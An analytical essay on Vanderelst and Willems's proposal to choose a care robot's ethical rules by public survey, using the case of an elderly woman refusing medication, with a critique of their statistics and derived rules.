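# Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems on choosing ethical rules for care robots by public survey

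## The problem of choosing a care robot's rules

A care robot helps look after a patient or an older person, at home or in an institution. Interest in care robots comes largely from the ageing of rich countries. Europe and North America had about 183 million people over 65 in 2016, and the US Census Bureau expected 251 million by 2030, according to *Survey* (2016), an article on the robotics news site Robohub. The hope is that robots will relieve nurses and relatives of some work and let people live at home for longer. A robot working without constant supervision will face situations in which its duties to the patient conflict, and somebody has to decide beforehand what it should do.

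In a 2020 paper in the International Journal of Social Robotics, Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems proposed choosing a care robot's ethical rules by public survey. Vanderelst is a roboticist who worked at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory when the project began and later moved to Cincinnati. Willems is a scholar of public management who was then in Hamburg and later moved to Vienna.

Their test case is Annie, an elderly woman who lives at home with an advanced care robot. The robot's main duty is to keep her safe and well, which includes reminding her to take her prescribed medicine. One day she refuses to take it. If the robot accepts her refusal, her health may suffer, which conflicts with the duty to do no harm (non-maleficence, in medical ethics). If it pressures her, it intrudes on her autonomy, her right to make her own decisions. If it tells her doctor or a relative, it discloses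 something she may have wanted to keep private. How these considerations balance depends on what the medicine prevents and on how far the robot goes, since a second reminder is a much smaller intrusion than a locked door.

Vanderelst and Willems picked medication refusal partly because it is ordinary. Nurses and family carers deal with it routinely, and they were impatient with the popular idea that machine ethics is about matters of life and death. Several earlier researchers had also used medication refusal as a test case, so it is possible to compare how a robot would act under different methods.

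### Following rules and choosing them

For a robot to behave well in Annie's house, an engineer has to build a machine that reliably follows its rules, and someone has to choose those rules. Vanderelst had already worked on the engineering. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) described a control layer that predicts the outcome of each possible action and checks it against fixed rules. They showed that changing one line of code made the same robot competitive or aggressive.

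The 2020 paper is about rule selection, which means deciding which ethical rules a robot should follow. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) had already distinguished between deciding which values to put into a machine and finding a way to implement them. Vanderelst and Willems thought there had since been encouraging progress on implementation but no workable method for selection. In 2016, they wrote that academics, engineers and lawmakers did most of the talking about robot ethics, even though the success of care robots would depend on the people who have to live with them. In a survey across 27 European countries, more than half of respondents wanted a ban on robots in care, and almost 90% were uncomfortable with robots looking after children or the elderly.

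### Rules from theory

One established way to choose a robot's rules is to start from an ethical theory or a charter of rights and derive instructions from it. Vanderelst and Willems called this the top-down approach, a term they took from *Artificial morality* (2005), by Allen, Smit and Wallach. Researchers have started from utilitarianism, Kant's ethics of duty and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Vanderelst and Willems judged that the results tend to be underspecified, inconsistent or impossible to compute. Allen and colleagues had explained that such problems arise because applying a moral principle may yield no action in a given case, or several incompatible ones. An agent required to weigh consequences also has no natural point at which to stop, because the consequences of any action continue without limit.

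Medication refusal is a fair test of these charges, since Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, worked it through in numbers. They gave a program three duties from medical ethics, each with a fixed weight: respect for autonomy (1), non-maleficence (0.74) and beneficence, the duty to do good (0.52). For every available action the program needs a number between −1 and 1 for how far the action serves each duty. It then computes

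morality = (1 × autonomy) + (0.74 × non-maleficence) + (0.52 × beneficence)

and picks the action with the highest total.

In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic out of an irrational fear of medicines, although it would almost certainly cure an infection that is otherwise likely to kill him. Trying again to persuade him somewhat reduces his autonomy (−0.5) but fully serves the other two duties (1 and 1), for a total of 0.76. Accepting his refusal reverses the signs of these values, for a total of about −0.76. The program therefore chooses to try again, as the bioethicists Buchanan and Brock recommended in the 1989 book from which Pontier and Hoorn took their cases.

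Buchanan and Brock held that the health worker must accept a refusal based on long-standing religious beliefs, since the decision is fully the patient's own. The formula gives the wrong answer here because acceptance scores 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.26, still far below 0.76. To fix this, Pontier and Hoorn added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any action that fully respects autonomy. With that rule, the program matched the ethicists in all six test cases.

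This supports Vanderelst and Willems only in part. The program's rules are specific and trivially easy to compute, but most of their content came from sources other than theory. The ranking of the three duties came from a consensus in medical ethics, the designers set the exact weights, and the extra rule came from a case that had gone wrong. Pontier and Hoorn also conceded that the public might not share the ethicists' view, and that most laypeople might well question a refusal of life-saving medicine. Their two antibiotic cases differ only in the patient's reason for refusing, which decides the answer, and Annie's story does not include a reason.

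Someone also has to choose the ethical theory, and the choice affects both how the robot's actions are classified and what it does. Suppose a patient declines a dose that would only make her more comfortable, and the robot can either notify a supervisor or keep quiet. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, counted notification as a serious violation of her autonomy and concluded that the robot should keep quiet. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, rejected this from a broadly Kantian position. On their account, violating someone's autonomy means interfering with something she has a coherent plan to do. The patient may prefer that the supervisor not find out, but that preference is not a plan, and the message does not stop her from doing anything. They argue that notification raises an issue of autonomy only if it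 takes away a privilege she planned to use, and even then her prior informed consent would remove the objection. Vanderelst and Willems instead treated telling a third party as a matter of privacy.

### Rules from examples

The bottom-up approach tries to avoid choosing an ethical theory by having a machine-learning system infer acceptable behaviour from examples. Vanderelst and Willems objected that such a system absorbs the biases and gaps of its training data, and that neither users nor developers can easily tell how it reaches a decision. Both problems weaken human control over the rules. These objections have held up better than their further claim that machine learning for ethical machines had not progressed beyond proofs of concept. That claim described the field around 2019 and is out of date, because companies now train widely used AI systems on human judgements of what is acceptable.

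The Andersons built a system for handling medication refusal and described it for general readers in *Robot Be Good*, published in Scientific American in 2010. They scored each action from −2 to 2 on how far it satisfied or violated each of the same three duties. For the patient who declines a comfort medicine, notifying the supervisor scores 0 on harm, 1 on benefit and −2 on autonomy, while keeping quiet scores 0, −1 and 2. The Andersons gave a learning program the ethicists' answers to four of the 18 distinct cases possible in this type of dilemma. The program started from the hypothesis that any action is preferable to any other, and narrowed that hypothesis until it fitted the four answers and excluded their opposites.

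The resulting principle was to challenge a patient's refusal if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some harm or sacrifice a large benefit. The principle also gave the ethicists' answer in the remaining 14 cases. The Andersons installed it in Nao, a small humanoid robot. An overseer, typically a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could cause, the most good that taking it could do, and how long it would take for the harm to occur or the good to be lost. Nao walks to the patient, brings the medicine and gives reminders. It e-mails the overseer once the patient stands to suffer harm or lose considerable benefit.

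Vanderelst and Willems's criticism fits this system poorly. The Andersons began with duties from moral theory, so the system is partly top-down, and anyone can read the principle it learned. Opacity is a better objection to neural networks, such as the one Marcello Guarini proposed in 2006 for sorting acceptable decisions from unacceptable ones.

The objection about training data does apply. The correct answers came from the same book by Buchanan and Brock that Pontier and Hoorn used, and Hooker and Kim found no justification in it, apart from its authors' expert opinion, for treating notification as a violation of autonomy. The ethicists had considered whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind, and the Andersons treated notifying an overseer as the robot's equivalent. But persuading Annie and reporting her are different acts, and a person could easily accept one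 and reject the other.

The Andersons asked whose ethical rules a robot should have. They answered that most ethicists agree about particular situations in a limited setting, and that machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists do not agree. Hooker and Kim replied that a machine cannot always abstain, because not choosing is also a choice. Annie's robot is in this position, since doing nothing after her refusal may leave her ill.

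### Rules from the people affected

Vanderelst and Willems wanted the rules to come from the people a care robot affects: patients, families, informal carers and health professionals. In their empirical approach, developers choose a setting and list the things the robot could do in it. They then ask people which of these actions are permissible under various circumstances. Where nearly everyone gives the same answer, the developers program it as a rule. Nobody has to define autonomy or assign it a weight. The rules also stay readable, which is one of several advantages that Vanderelst and Willems claimed for surveys.

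Tying the questions to one setting is sensible. Pontier and Hoorn mention a hospital robot called TUG that workers on a post-natal ward loved. Workers on an oncology ward found it rude and annoying, and some kicked it. General principles about good care would have done little to predict the difference.

In 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University had already proposed basing a robot's ethics on the views of many people rather than a few experts. Their algorithms would search the web for what people consider acceptable and apply statistics to the results. Pontier and Hoorn objected that such a machine would copy average human behaviour, including misbehaviour. A questionnaire partly avoids this problem because it asks people what they find acceptable rather than recording what they do, but its results can be no better than the respondents' judgement. The Andersons doubted that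 ordinary people are the best judges of ethical dilemmas. Hooker and Kim distrusted the intuitions of both experts and laypeople, citing experiments in which morally irrelevant details swayed people's answers.

Vanderelst and Willems defend surveying the public by arguing that, for humans too, the limits of acceptable conduct are whatever the social group accepts, and that norms arise when many people consistently make the same trade-offs. If that is right, asking the group is the most direct way to find the rules. The Andersons, like most ethicists by their account, reject the premise because they think a society can approve of something that is wrong. The dispute hardly matters for whether the robot may remind Annie twice, but it matters much more for whether the robot may restrain her. In that case, a developer would want some protection for the patient that does not depend on majority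 opinion.

An earlier public poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, collected 325 responses on two cases, reported in Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015). In one, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic whose doctor has told her to stop drinking, orders her robot to fetch her a drink. In the other, Jack, who is 42, severely obese and partly paralysed after a stroke, orders junk food. More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it. Fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it, and almost half of those who had answered "always" for a patient's own robot switched to "never". Yet when asked directly whether a robot's obedience should depend on its owner, respondents split evenly.

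Because people's stated principles were a poor guide to their verdicts, Vanderelst and Willems have good reason to ask about concrete cases. But the cases can omit details that affect the answers. Ownership of the robot changed a large share of them, and Annie's story does not specify who owns hers. Answers could also depend on what the person wants from the robot. Emma and Jack want its help in harming themselves, whereas Annie only wants it to leave her alone. One respondent suggested that the robot should refuse once or twice and then obey, but a questionnaire listing single actions would not capture that sequence.

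Vanderelst and Willems published Annie's story on the same site on 12 August 2016 and invited readers to fill in a linked questionnaire. They explained in advance how they would interpret the results. If most respondents agreed on how to weigh Annie's well-being against her privacy and autonomy, it might be possible to design a robot with agreed ethical behaviour. If the answers varied widely, ethical behaviour would be a matter of opinion, and each user might have to tune the robot substantially before using it. The data in their 2020 paper came from a separate online panel, and by then they were looking for rules that all or nearly all respondents accepted.

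## The survey and how far people agreed

To test their empirical approach, Vanderelst and Willems acted as developers who need rules for Annie's robot. Respondents to their online questionnaire first ranked the robot's possible actions by how far each one violates the patient's privacy or autonomy. They then marked the actions they considered permissible for each of eight conditions that Annie might develop without her medicine.

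### Twelve actions

Six of the actions concern Annie's privacy:

- take no action
- record her decision in a private file that only legally authorised people can open, in an emergency
- text a trusted person whom she has selected
- text her doctor
- text a list of people whom the doctor has selected, and which she cannot change
- text a list of people who are to be notified of problems, and which she cannot change

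The other six concern her autonomy:

- accept her decision
- repeat the request
- refuse her other orders until she takes the medicine
- take away entertainment until she takes it, for example by shutting down the television, radio and internet
- restrict where she can go until she takes it, for example by blocking a doorway
- restrain her and give her the medicine by force

Vanderelst and Willems wanted actions that a robot could perform, at least in principle. Any connected robot can keep records and send messages, and one linked to a home automation system could switch off a television or close a sliding door. They knew of no robot that could restrain a person, but they thought such a robot was credible because robots that lift patients already exist.

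The autonomy list is harsher than the privacy list, because it ends in physical force while the privacy list goes no further than a text message to several people. Neither list includes asking Annie why she doesn't want the medicine, which is probably the first thing a nurse would do.

### Eight conditions

In each of eight cases, respondents read that Annie did not want to take her medicine as prescribed and would develop an episode of a particular condition without it. They also read a short description of the condition in everyday language, which for severe neck pain included difficulty turning the head and lifting things, headaches, arm pain, poor sleep, tiredness and worry. None of the conditions was fatal. Vanderelst and Willems chose them to cover a wide range of disability weights, which measure how bad a condition is from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death).

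| Condition | Disability weight | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mild vision impairment | 0.003 | 0.001–0.007 |
| Mild anxiety disorder | 0.030 | 0.018–0.046 |
| Severe neck pain | 0.229 | 0.153–0.317 |
| Severe diarrhoea | 0.247 | 0.164–0.348 |
| Migraine | 0.441 | 0.294–0.588 |
| Severe Parkinson's disease | 0.574 | 0.396–0.730 |
| Severe depression | 0.658 | 0.477–0.807 |
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.778 | 0.606–0.900 |

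*Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) is the source of the weights and intervals, though it lists severe Parkinson's disease at 0.575 rather than 0.574. The Global Burden of Disease study compares how much health people worldwide lose to different diseases and injuries, which requires a common scale for conditions that don't kill.

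The scale is based mainly on simple comparisons, in which respondents read descriptions of two people with different conditions and choose the healthier one. The more respondents agree on a choice, the further apart the two conditions probably are in severity. A statistical model (a probit regression) converts the frequencies of these choices into distances between conditions.

Distances alone do not show where death lies on the scale, so researchers add a second kind of question. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*. Respondents choose which of two health programmes produced the greater benefit. One prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that causes rapid death. The other prevented between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting an illness that isn't fatal but causes lifelong problems.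 If respondents judged preventing 1,000 deaths and preventing 2,000 cases of some illness to be equally beneficial, that illness's weight would be about 0.5.

This second question worked badly in the general population. Haagsma and colleagues found that answers in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden changed less than expected as the number of people in the second programme grew. Salomon and colleagues therefore fixed the ends of the scale with answers from an earlier open web survey, in which 93% of respondents had higher education. The weights pool the surveys from these four countries with earlier ones from the rest of the world, for a total of almost 61,000 respondents, although Vanderelst and Willems described them as the product of the four European web surveys.

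The weights measure severity well enough to separate mild anxiety from severe depression, but they are less reliable for conditions with similar weights. The intervals for the three worst conditions overlap heavily, and neck pain and diarrhoea have nearly the same weight.

The weights also measure only how bad a condition is while someone has it, not how long it lasts. Salomon and colleagues asked some respondents to imagine the conditions lasting a week and others a lifetime, and the results were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98). Migraine and severe Parkinson's disease are not far apart on this scale, although only Parkinson's disease is permanent. Anyone deciding whether a robot should override Annie would want to consider how long a condition lasts.

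Another difficulty is that the two conditions with the highest weights differ in kind from the rest. The standard description of severe depression includes losing touch with reality and wanting to harm or kill oneself, and the one for acute schizophrenia also includes sometimes being violent. If respondents let the robot do more in these cases, they may have been reacting to the danger, or to doubts about Annie's judgement, rather than to how much health she stood to lose.

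### The respondents

Vanderelst and Willems recruited respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. They noted that such surveys typically cost less than a dollar per response and take less than a day. After four of the eight cases, respondents answered a control question about which condition they had just read.

Vanderelst and Willems kept 223 of the 304 people who completed the questionnaire. They excluded anyone who had failed a control question, whose internet address appeared to be outside the United States, or who shared an internet address with another respondent. Losing more than a quarter of the sample is a real drawback, but answers from people who can't remember which illness they have just read about are not useful in a study of how illness affects judgement.

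The remaining respondents were aged 19 to 67, with a median age of 34, and 47% were women. Most were employees or self-employed and had at least finished high school. They described themselves as moderately to very interested in science and technology. Few worked in health care, so the survey largely missed one of the stakeholder groups Vanderelst and Willems had named.

### Agreement on what is intrusive

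For the ranking task, respondents dragged the six actions in each list into order. The software shuffled the starting order for each person, so that the order on the screen would not favour any particular ranking. Vanderelst and Willems measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings cancel each other out. With m respondents and n actions, and no ties,

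W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Each action's total is the sum of the ranks that all respondents gave it. S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. S is large when respondents agree, because some actions then get very low totals and others very high ones, whereas disagreement leaves the totals close together. The rest of the formula divides S by its largest possible value.

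W was 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy. These numbers are easier to interpret as correlations between individual people. The ecologist Pierre Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, gives the relation between W and the average Spearman correlation, which is 1 for two identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Rearranged, it is

average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

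The average rank correlation between pairs of respondents is (223 × 0.37 − 1) / 222, or about 0.37, for privacy and about 0.64 for autonomy. Converting W to this average makes almost no difference with 223 respondents, but it would with a small panel. For example, with two people, a W of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of zero.

With six actions to rank, the average correlation of 0.37 for privacy means that two respondents typically placed the same action about 1.9 positions apart (root mean square), compared with about 1.5 for autonomy. Two people ranking at random would be about 2.4 positions apart, so agreement on privacy was only a little better than chance.

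Vanderelst and Willems called both results mediocre, which seems right for privacy but somewhat harsh for autonomy. The difference in agreement probably has much to do with the lists. The autonomy actions have a fairly obvious order, from accepting the refusal to using force. On the privacy list, respondents had to decide whether it is worse to tell Annie's doctor or a friend, and to compare two groups of unknown people. The last item was also confusingly worded, describing people "who have been asked to be notified".

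### Agreement on what is permissible

In the second task, respondents saw the eight conditions in random order and, for each one, selected every action they considered permissible from all 12. This produced answers on 96 action-condition pairs. An unticked box is slightly ambiguous, because the respondent could have objected to the action or only preferred another one. Vanderelst and Willems counted it as a judgement that the action was not permissible.

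On about half of the 96 pairs, more than 75% of respondents gave the same answer. This is weaker agreement than it sounds, because there were only two possible answers, so 75% is halfway between an even split and unanimity. With 223 respondents, up to 55 people could have disagreed with the majority on a pair above 75%.

There is also sampling error. For a true share of 75%, the usual 95% margin is

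1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 223) ≈ 0.057

or about 6 percentage points. A pair that came out at 76% could easily have fallen below the threshold with another 223 people from the same source. The figure of one half is therefore approximate, although pairs on which nearly everyone agreed are safe from this problem.

People agreed most clearly about the mildest and harshest ways of dealing with Annie directly. They found it very acceptable for the robot to repeat its request, and they rejected physical restraint for all eight conditions, including acute schizophrenia. For the four least severe conditions, they also mostly rejected taking away her entertainment and restricting her movements. For acute schizophrenia, they agreed that the robot had to do something. For the three most severe conditions, they agreed that it could record her decision and text her doctor or a trusted person. Vanderelst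 and Willems based their five rules on these agreements.

Respondents disagreed mostly about the cases in between. For less severe conditions, they disagreed about even modest intrusions on privacy, such as messaging the doctor. For the most severe conditions, they accepted messaging the doctor but disagreed about texting a whole list of people. They also disagreed about which restrictions on Annie's autonomy were acceptable when she had severe Parkinson's disease, severe depression or acute schizophrenia. Developers most need guidance in these cases, because the robot could do serious harm either by stepping in or by holding back.

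People may have split because they saw the same action differently. Someone who thinks a text to the doctor is a trivial intrusion might permit it for neck pain, while someone who thinks it a grave one might not, even if both would accept the same amount of intrusion. Vanderelst and Willems checked this by recalculating the shares by the rank each respondent had given an action. For instance, they compared everyone's verdict on whatever action that person had ranked third. If differences in ranking were behind the disagreement, people should have agreed more when compared this way, but they did not.

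This result is useful because it suggests that people can agree on how actions compare and still disagree on when an intrusion is justified. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a ranking shows only the order of the actions. Two people may both rank texting the doctor third, though one considers it harmless and the other a betrayal. Rating each action on a fixed scale would have been a better test, though people also use such scales differently.

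### The effect of severity

Vanderelst and Willems also wanted to know whether respondents had paid attention to how bad each condition was. They ran a linear regression with the share of permissible actions as the outcome. With their coefficients, the predicted share is

share = 0.3243 + 0.1270 × privacy + 0.1322 × weight + 0.1460 × privacy × weight

where "privacy" is 1 for the privacy list and 0 for the autonomy list, and "weight" is the disability weight. The last term allows severity to have a different effect on the two lists.

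The predicted share of autonomy actions that the average respondent would permit rises from about 0.32 in the mildest case, mild vision impairment, to 0.43 in the worst, acute schizophrenia. That is an increase from about two of the six actions to two and a half. For privacy, the share rises from 0.45 to 0.67, or from a little under three actions to four.

Respondents took severity into account, as the effect of the disability weight was statistically significant (p = 0.018). The evidence that severity matters more for privacy than for autonomy is weaker. The estimated slope for privacy is twice as steep as the slope for autonomy, but the interaction term is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054, 95% interval −0.003 to 0.295).

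Vanderelst and Willems appear to have fitted this regression to only 16 data points, one average for each combination of eight conditions and two lists. They did not state this, but it can be inferred from their published statistics. The interaction has a t-value of 2.133, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.054 if there are 12 degrees of freedom (16 data points minus four coefficients). With thousands of individual answers, the same t-value would give a p-value of about 0.03. The widths of the reported intervals also fit 12 degrees of freedom.

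Using averages is legitimate, but it limits what the regression can show. The standard calculation assumes that the 16 points are independent, which they are not, because the same 223 people contributed to all of them. The averages also don't show how far people agreed. A predicted share of 0.43 could mean that everyone permits the same few actions or that people permit entirely different ones.

The regression also probably understates how much severity matters. Each list includes one option that leaves Annie alone, either taking no action or accepting her decision. As a condition gets worse, people should become less willing to permit these options and more willing to permit interventions, so the two changes partly cancel out in the average. The higher share for privacy does not show that people value privacy less than autonomy, because the privacy list contains nothing as drastic as restraint.

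### Why people disagreed

Vanderelst and Willems suspected that the disagreement came partly from how they designed the survey. The robot was hypothetical and much of the situation was left open, so respondents had to fill in the details. One person may have imagined a clumsy machine and another a competent nurse. Vanderelst and Willems also did not specify in the cases whether Annie understood the consequences of refusing or had agreed beforehand to let the robot contact anyone.

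There is good evidence that such details can change people's answers. Salomon and colleagues found that the disability weight for complete hearing loss rose more than sixfold, from 0.033 to 0.215, after researchers revised its description to mention difficulties in communicating with and relating to other people. Different assumptions about Annie could likewise divide people over a text message.

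Some of the disagreement may also have been noise. Salomon and colleagues gave the same comparison to 7,810 people at the beginning and end of a session, and 29% changed their answer. Vanderelst and Willems asked about each action-condition pair only once, so we can't tell from their data which people firmly disagreed with the majority and which were unsure and might have changed their answer if asked again.

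To support their explanation, Vanderelst and Willems compared attitudes to imagined robots with attitudes to real ones. They cited the European survey in which most respondents wanted to ban robots from care, and a Japanese survey by Nomura and colleagues in which 24% to 42% of respondents were highly anxious about robots in care and education. Studies of care robots already in use have generally found positive attitudes. Vanderelst and Willems concluded that people imagine unrealistic things about a robot they have never encountered. They predicted that respondents would agree more about the actions of a specific, real robot in a specific setting.

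The prediction is plausible, but this evidence supports it only weakly. The evidence concerns how much people like care robots, and people who like a robot can still disagree about whether it should report them to their doctor. More detail would remove disagreements that come from different assumptions, but not those between people who picture the same robot and the same Annie and still weigh her health against her privacy differently. To find out how much of the disagreement is of each kind, researchers would have to give one group the bare story and another a full description of an actual robot, then compare how often people within each group agree.

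## From survey answers to five rules

Vanderelst and Willems turned the areas of clearest agreement into five rules for Annie's robot.

| Rule | Answers behind it |
|---|---|
| 1. Always repeat the request to take the medicine. | Respondents found this very acceptable. |
| 2. Never restrain the patient. | Respondents rejected restraint for all eight conditions. |
| 3. Always take some action in a case of acute schizophrenia. | Respondents agreed that taking no action was unacceptable in this case. |
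| 4. For a severe condition, record the refusal and inform the doctor, a trusted person or both. | Respondents accepted all three actions for severe Parkinson's disease, severe depression and acute schizophrenia. |
| 5. Never constrain the autonomy of a person with a less severe condition. | For the four mildest conditions, respondents mostly rejected taking away entertainment, restricting movement and restraint. |

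### Three refusals

Suppose Annie refuses a medicine that prevents severe depression. The robot asks again, records her refusal and texts her doctor or a person she trusts, or both. It may not hold her down. The rules don't specify whether it may switch off the television or block the doorway until she gives in, because respondents disagreed about this kind of pressure in the severe cases. The rules also let the developer choose who receives the text, although disclosing her refusal to a friend Annie picked herself is very different from disclosing it to her doctor.

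If the medicine prevents mild anxiety, the robot again repeats its request. It may not restrain Annie, take away her entertainment or restrict her movements. The rules leave open whether it may tell her doctor, which is probably the decision she would care about most. They also don't set a number of reminders after which the robot should give up.

Migraine's disability weight of 0.441 falls between those of the four mildest conditions and the three most severe, and Vanderelst and Willems did not mention migraine when they derived the rules. The robot must ask again and must not use force, but the rules don't cover the options in between. To apply the rules to other illnesses, a developer would need a cut-off for "severe", which could lie anywhere between 0.247 (severe diarrhoea) and 0.574 (severe Parkinson's disease). The weights are too imprecise to place migraine in either group, because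 its uncertainty interval overlaps with those of both these conditions.

Programming only what people agree on leaves gaps, and where no rule applies, the robot will do whatever its developer made the default. Pontier and Hoorn's formula has no such gaps, but it picked the wrong action for the patient with religious objections until they added a special rule. Gaps are acceptable as long as the developer knows where they are and arranges for a person to step in when the robot reaches a gap.

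### From permissible to required

Vanderelst and Willems did not examine how closely the wording of their rules follows from the answers. Comparing the two turns up several problems.

Vanderelst and Willems asked which actions were permissible, but three of their rules tell the robot what it must do. The answers directly support prohibitions, because a robot should not do what people find impermissible, but an action is required only if leaving it out would be impermissible. There is evidence of this for acute schizophrenia, where respondents rejected taking no action. For severe depression and severe Parkinson's disease, they reported only that people accepted recording the refusal and telling someone. These answers support "the robot may tell the doctor", which is a weaker rule than "the robot should tell the doctor". The difference matters if Annie asks the robot to keep her refusal private.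 Asking respondents whether it would be wrong for the robot *not* to send the message would settle which rule people want.

The requirement to record the refusal and also inform someone has a further weakness, because people can accept each action without accepting both together. If 80% of respondents permit one action and 80% permit the other, as few as 60% may permit both, and some of those respondents may think of the actions as alternatives.

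The 75% mark is also well short of the near-unanimity that Vanderelst and Willems wanted, and they did not say how much agreement an answer needs to become a rule. A single threshold may be the wrong idea anyway, because the harm to a dissenting quarter depends on the rule. Banning force does little harm to people who would allow it, but requiring a message to the doctor overrides objectors in their own homes.

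Rule 5 is broader than the answers it is based on. Respondents mostly rejected three particular actions for the mild conditions, but the rule forbids constraining the patient's autonomy at all. Taken literally, it also forbids the robot to refuse Annie's other orders until she takes the medicine, an action on the survey's autonomy list that is not one of the three. It might even forbid repeating the request, which rule 1 requires. Vanderelst and Willems said that respondents did not see a repeated request as a violation of autonomy. But respondents only ranked the actions relative to each other and marked which were permissible, so they may have considered repetition a small, justified violation. Pontier and Hoorn counted a second attempt at persuasion as reducing autonomy by half a point.

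The rules also apply to "a patient with" a severe or less severe condition, but respondents judged cases in which Annie would develop the condition if she went without the medicine. A robot that followed the rules literally would therefore report a severely depressed patient for refusing an antihistamine. The rules could easily be fixed by referring to the condition that the medicine prevents.

The missing information about Annie's competence is harder to fix. Neither the survey nor the longer version of her story that Vanderelst and Willems published on Robohub mentions whether she is able to make this decision, and the Andersons' principle for challenging a refusal depends on that. In the survey, the episode of schizophrenia is in the future, so Annie may be lucid when she refuses. Respondents who pictured her as already psychotic were judging a different case from those who did not, and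 a rule based on their combined answers does not distinguish between the two cases.

### The advantages claimed for surveys

Vanderelst and Willems claimed five advantages for their approach: low cost, human control, rules that developers can implement, legitimacy and transparency.

The claim about cost is sound, since the 304 completed questionnaires probably cost about as much as a few hours of a consultant's time. But Vanderelst and Willems said the people to ask are patients with dementia, their relatives and their nurses, who are harder to recruit than an online panel.

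Developers could also implement most of the rules, since each one specifies something a robot can do. For every prescription, somebody would still have to give the robot information on what the medicine prevents and how bad that is, as an overseer does for the Andersons' Nao.

Transparency is the most convincing advantage over machine learning. Because the five rules are explicit, anyone can compare them with the survey answers and object, as in the criticisms above. Human control is more limited than it sounds. Respondents could only tick options that Vanderelst and Willems had chosen, and the two researchers also chose the illnesses and decided how much agreement was enough. The survey could not have produced a rule telling the robot to ask Annie for her reasons, because that action was not among the options.

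Vanderelst and Willems also said that surveys, unlike training data, can be designed to minimise bias. But the wording of a question can introduce bias. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, cite research showing that people's answers to moral dilemmas shifted with their mood and with how researchers framed the question. Some critics have doubted even the strong public support for euthanasia on these grounds. The Moral Machine, a website, asked millions of visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences in Ethics of Self-Driving Cars* criticises it on similar grounds, arguing that choices in the design of such an experiment can distort its findings. A developer can test for this cheaply by giving different wordings to different groups, and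 should drop any rule whose support depends on the wording.

Vanderelst and Willems' most ambitious claim is that a survey makes the resulting rules more legitimate, because it imitates the social and democratic processes through which people agree on policies. The obvious objection is the Andersons' point that a majority can be wrong. Savulescu and colleagues point out that nearly everyone once held views about women and heretics that now count as prejudice. They argue that a preference for saving one's own ethnic group should not influence how a car behaves, however many people share it. They also repeat John Stuart Mill's warning that majority rule can oppress minorities.

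They nevertheless reject the conclusion that developers should ignore the public and consult moral theory. Theories give conflicting answers, and all or most of them rest partly on the intuitions of a small number of philosophers, whose judgements also change with framing. Leaving out everyone else would risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". An intuition that people in many cultures share, and that nobody has traced to a bias, deserves some weight as evidence. In a democracy, public support is also a reason for a policy, though not a decisive one.

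Savulescu and colleagues therefore propose using survey results as one input to a deliberation that tries to reconcile public attitudes, behaviour and ethical principles. They would give public attitudes much more weight where there is reasonable moral disagreement than where there is an ethical consensus. The five rules don't fit this proposal well. The ban on restraint hardly needs a survey to support it, because few ethicists would let a robot force medicine on a woman who might be competent to refuse it. Public opinion would be most useful on whether to report a refusal of a minor medicine, where the Andersons disagreed with Hooker and Kim, but the respondents were also divided on that question.

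Even someone who wants the public to decide can object that a paid online panel is not the public. Nobody elected the 223 respondents or drew them at random from the population, and they did not discuss the case with each other. The Moral Machine team claims less for a far larger dataset of forty million decisions. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, they write that their visitors were not a representative sample and that engineers should not program the answers directly into cars. They want policymakers to use such data to anticipate public reactions or to break a tie when experts disagree, and to be ready to explain why if they overrule the public. Annie's survey, too, is better described as evidence about what people would accept, which a hospital, regulator or legislature could use in making a decision for which it is accountable.

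### Where people disagree

One way to deal with disagreement is to let each user tune the robot, as Vanderelst and Willems suggested in 2016. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated such a robot in a case much like Annie's. A resident keeps postponing or acknowledging reminders but never takes the medicine. The robot can remind the resident again, record the missed dose for later review, or alert a care worker immediately. Three settings determine its "character": the weight given to the resident's autonomy, the weight given to well-being, and the tolerance for risk. The robot also has a fixed set of rules and a store of cases judged by a practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care.

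Ramanayake and Nallur tested four characters in six cases, which differed in how much the medicine mattered and whether the resident had already missed two doses. All four characters alerted the care worker when a missed dose could be fatal, as with insulin, and when the resident had already missed two doses of a moderately important medicine. In the other three cases, the characters responded differently. When the medicine was a painkiller and the resident had missed no earlier doses, the character that valued autonomy and tolerated risk eventually just recorded the refusal, while the one that put well-being first alerted the care worker after a further reminder failed. A cautious character that valued autonomy kept reminding the resident indefinitely.

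This is a sensible way to divide the decisions, and it would suit the survey's split between severe and mild cases on privacy. The simulation also casts doubt on the instruction to *always* repeat the request. Each further reminder lowered the autonomy score by another 0.1, and one of the two ethicists who rated the robots gave endless reminders 2 out of 5. That rating is weak evidence, because the same ethicist gave identical behaviour a 3 when it came from a robot with a different character, but common sense also counts against endless reminders.

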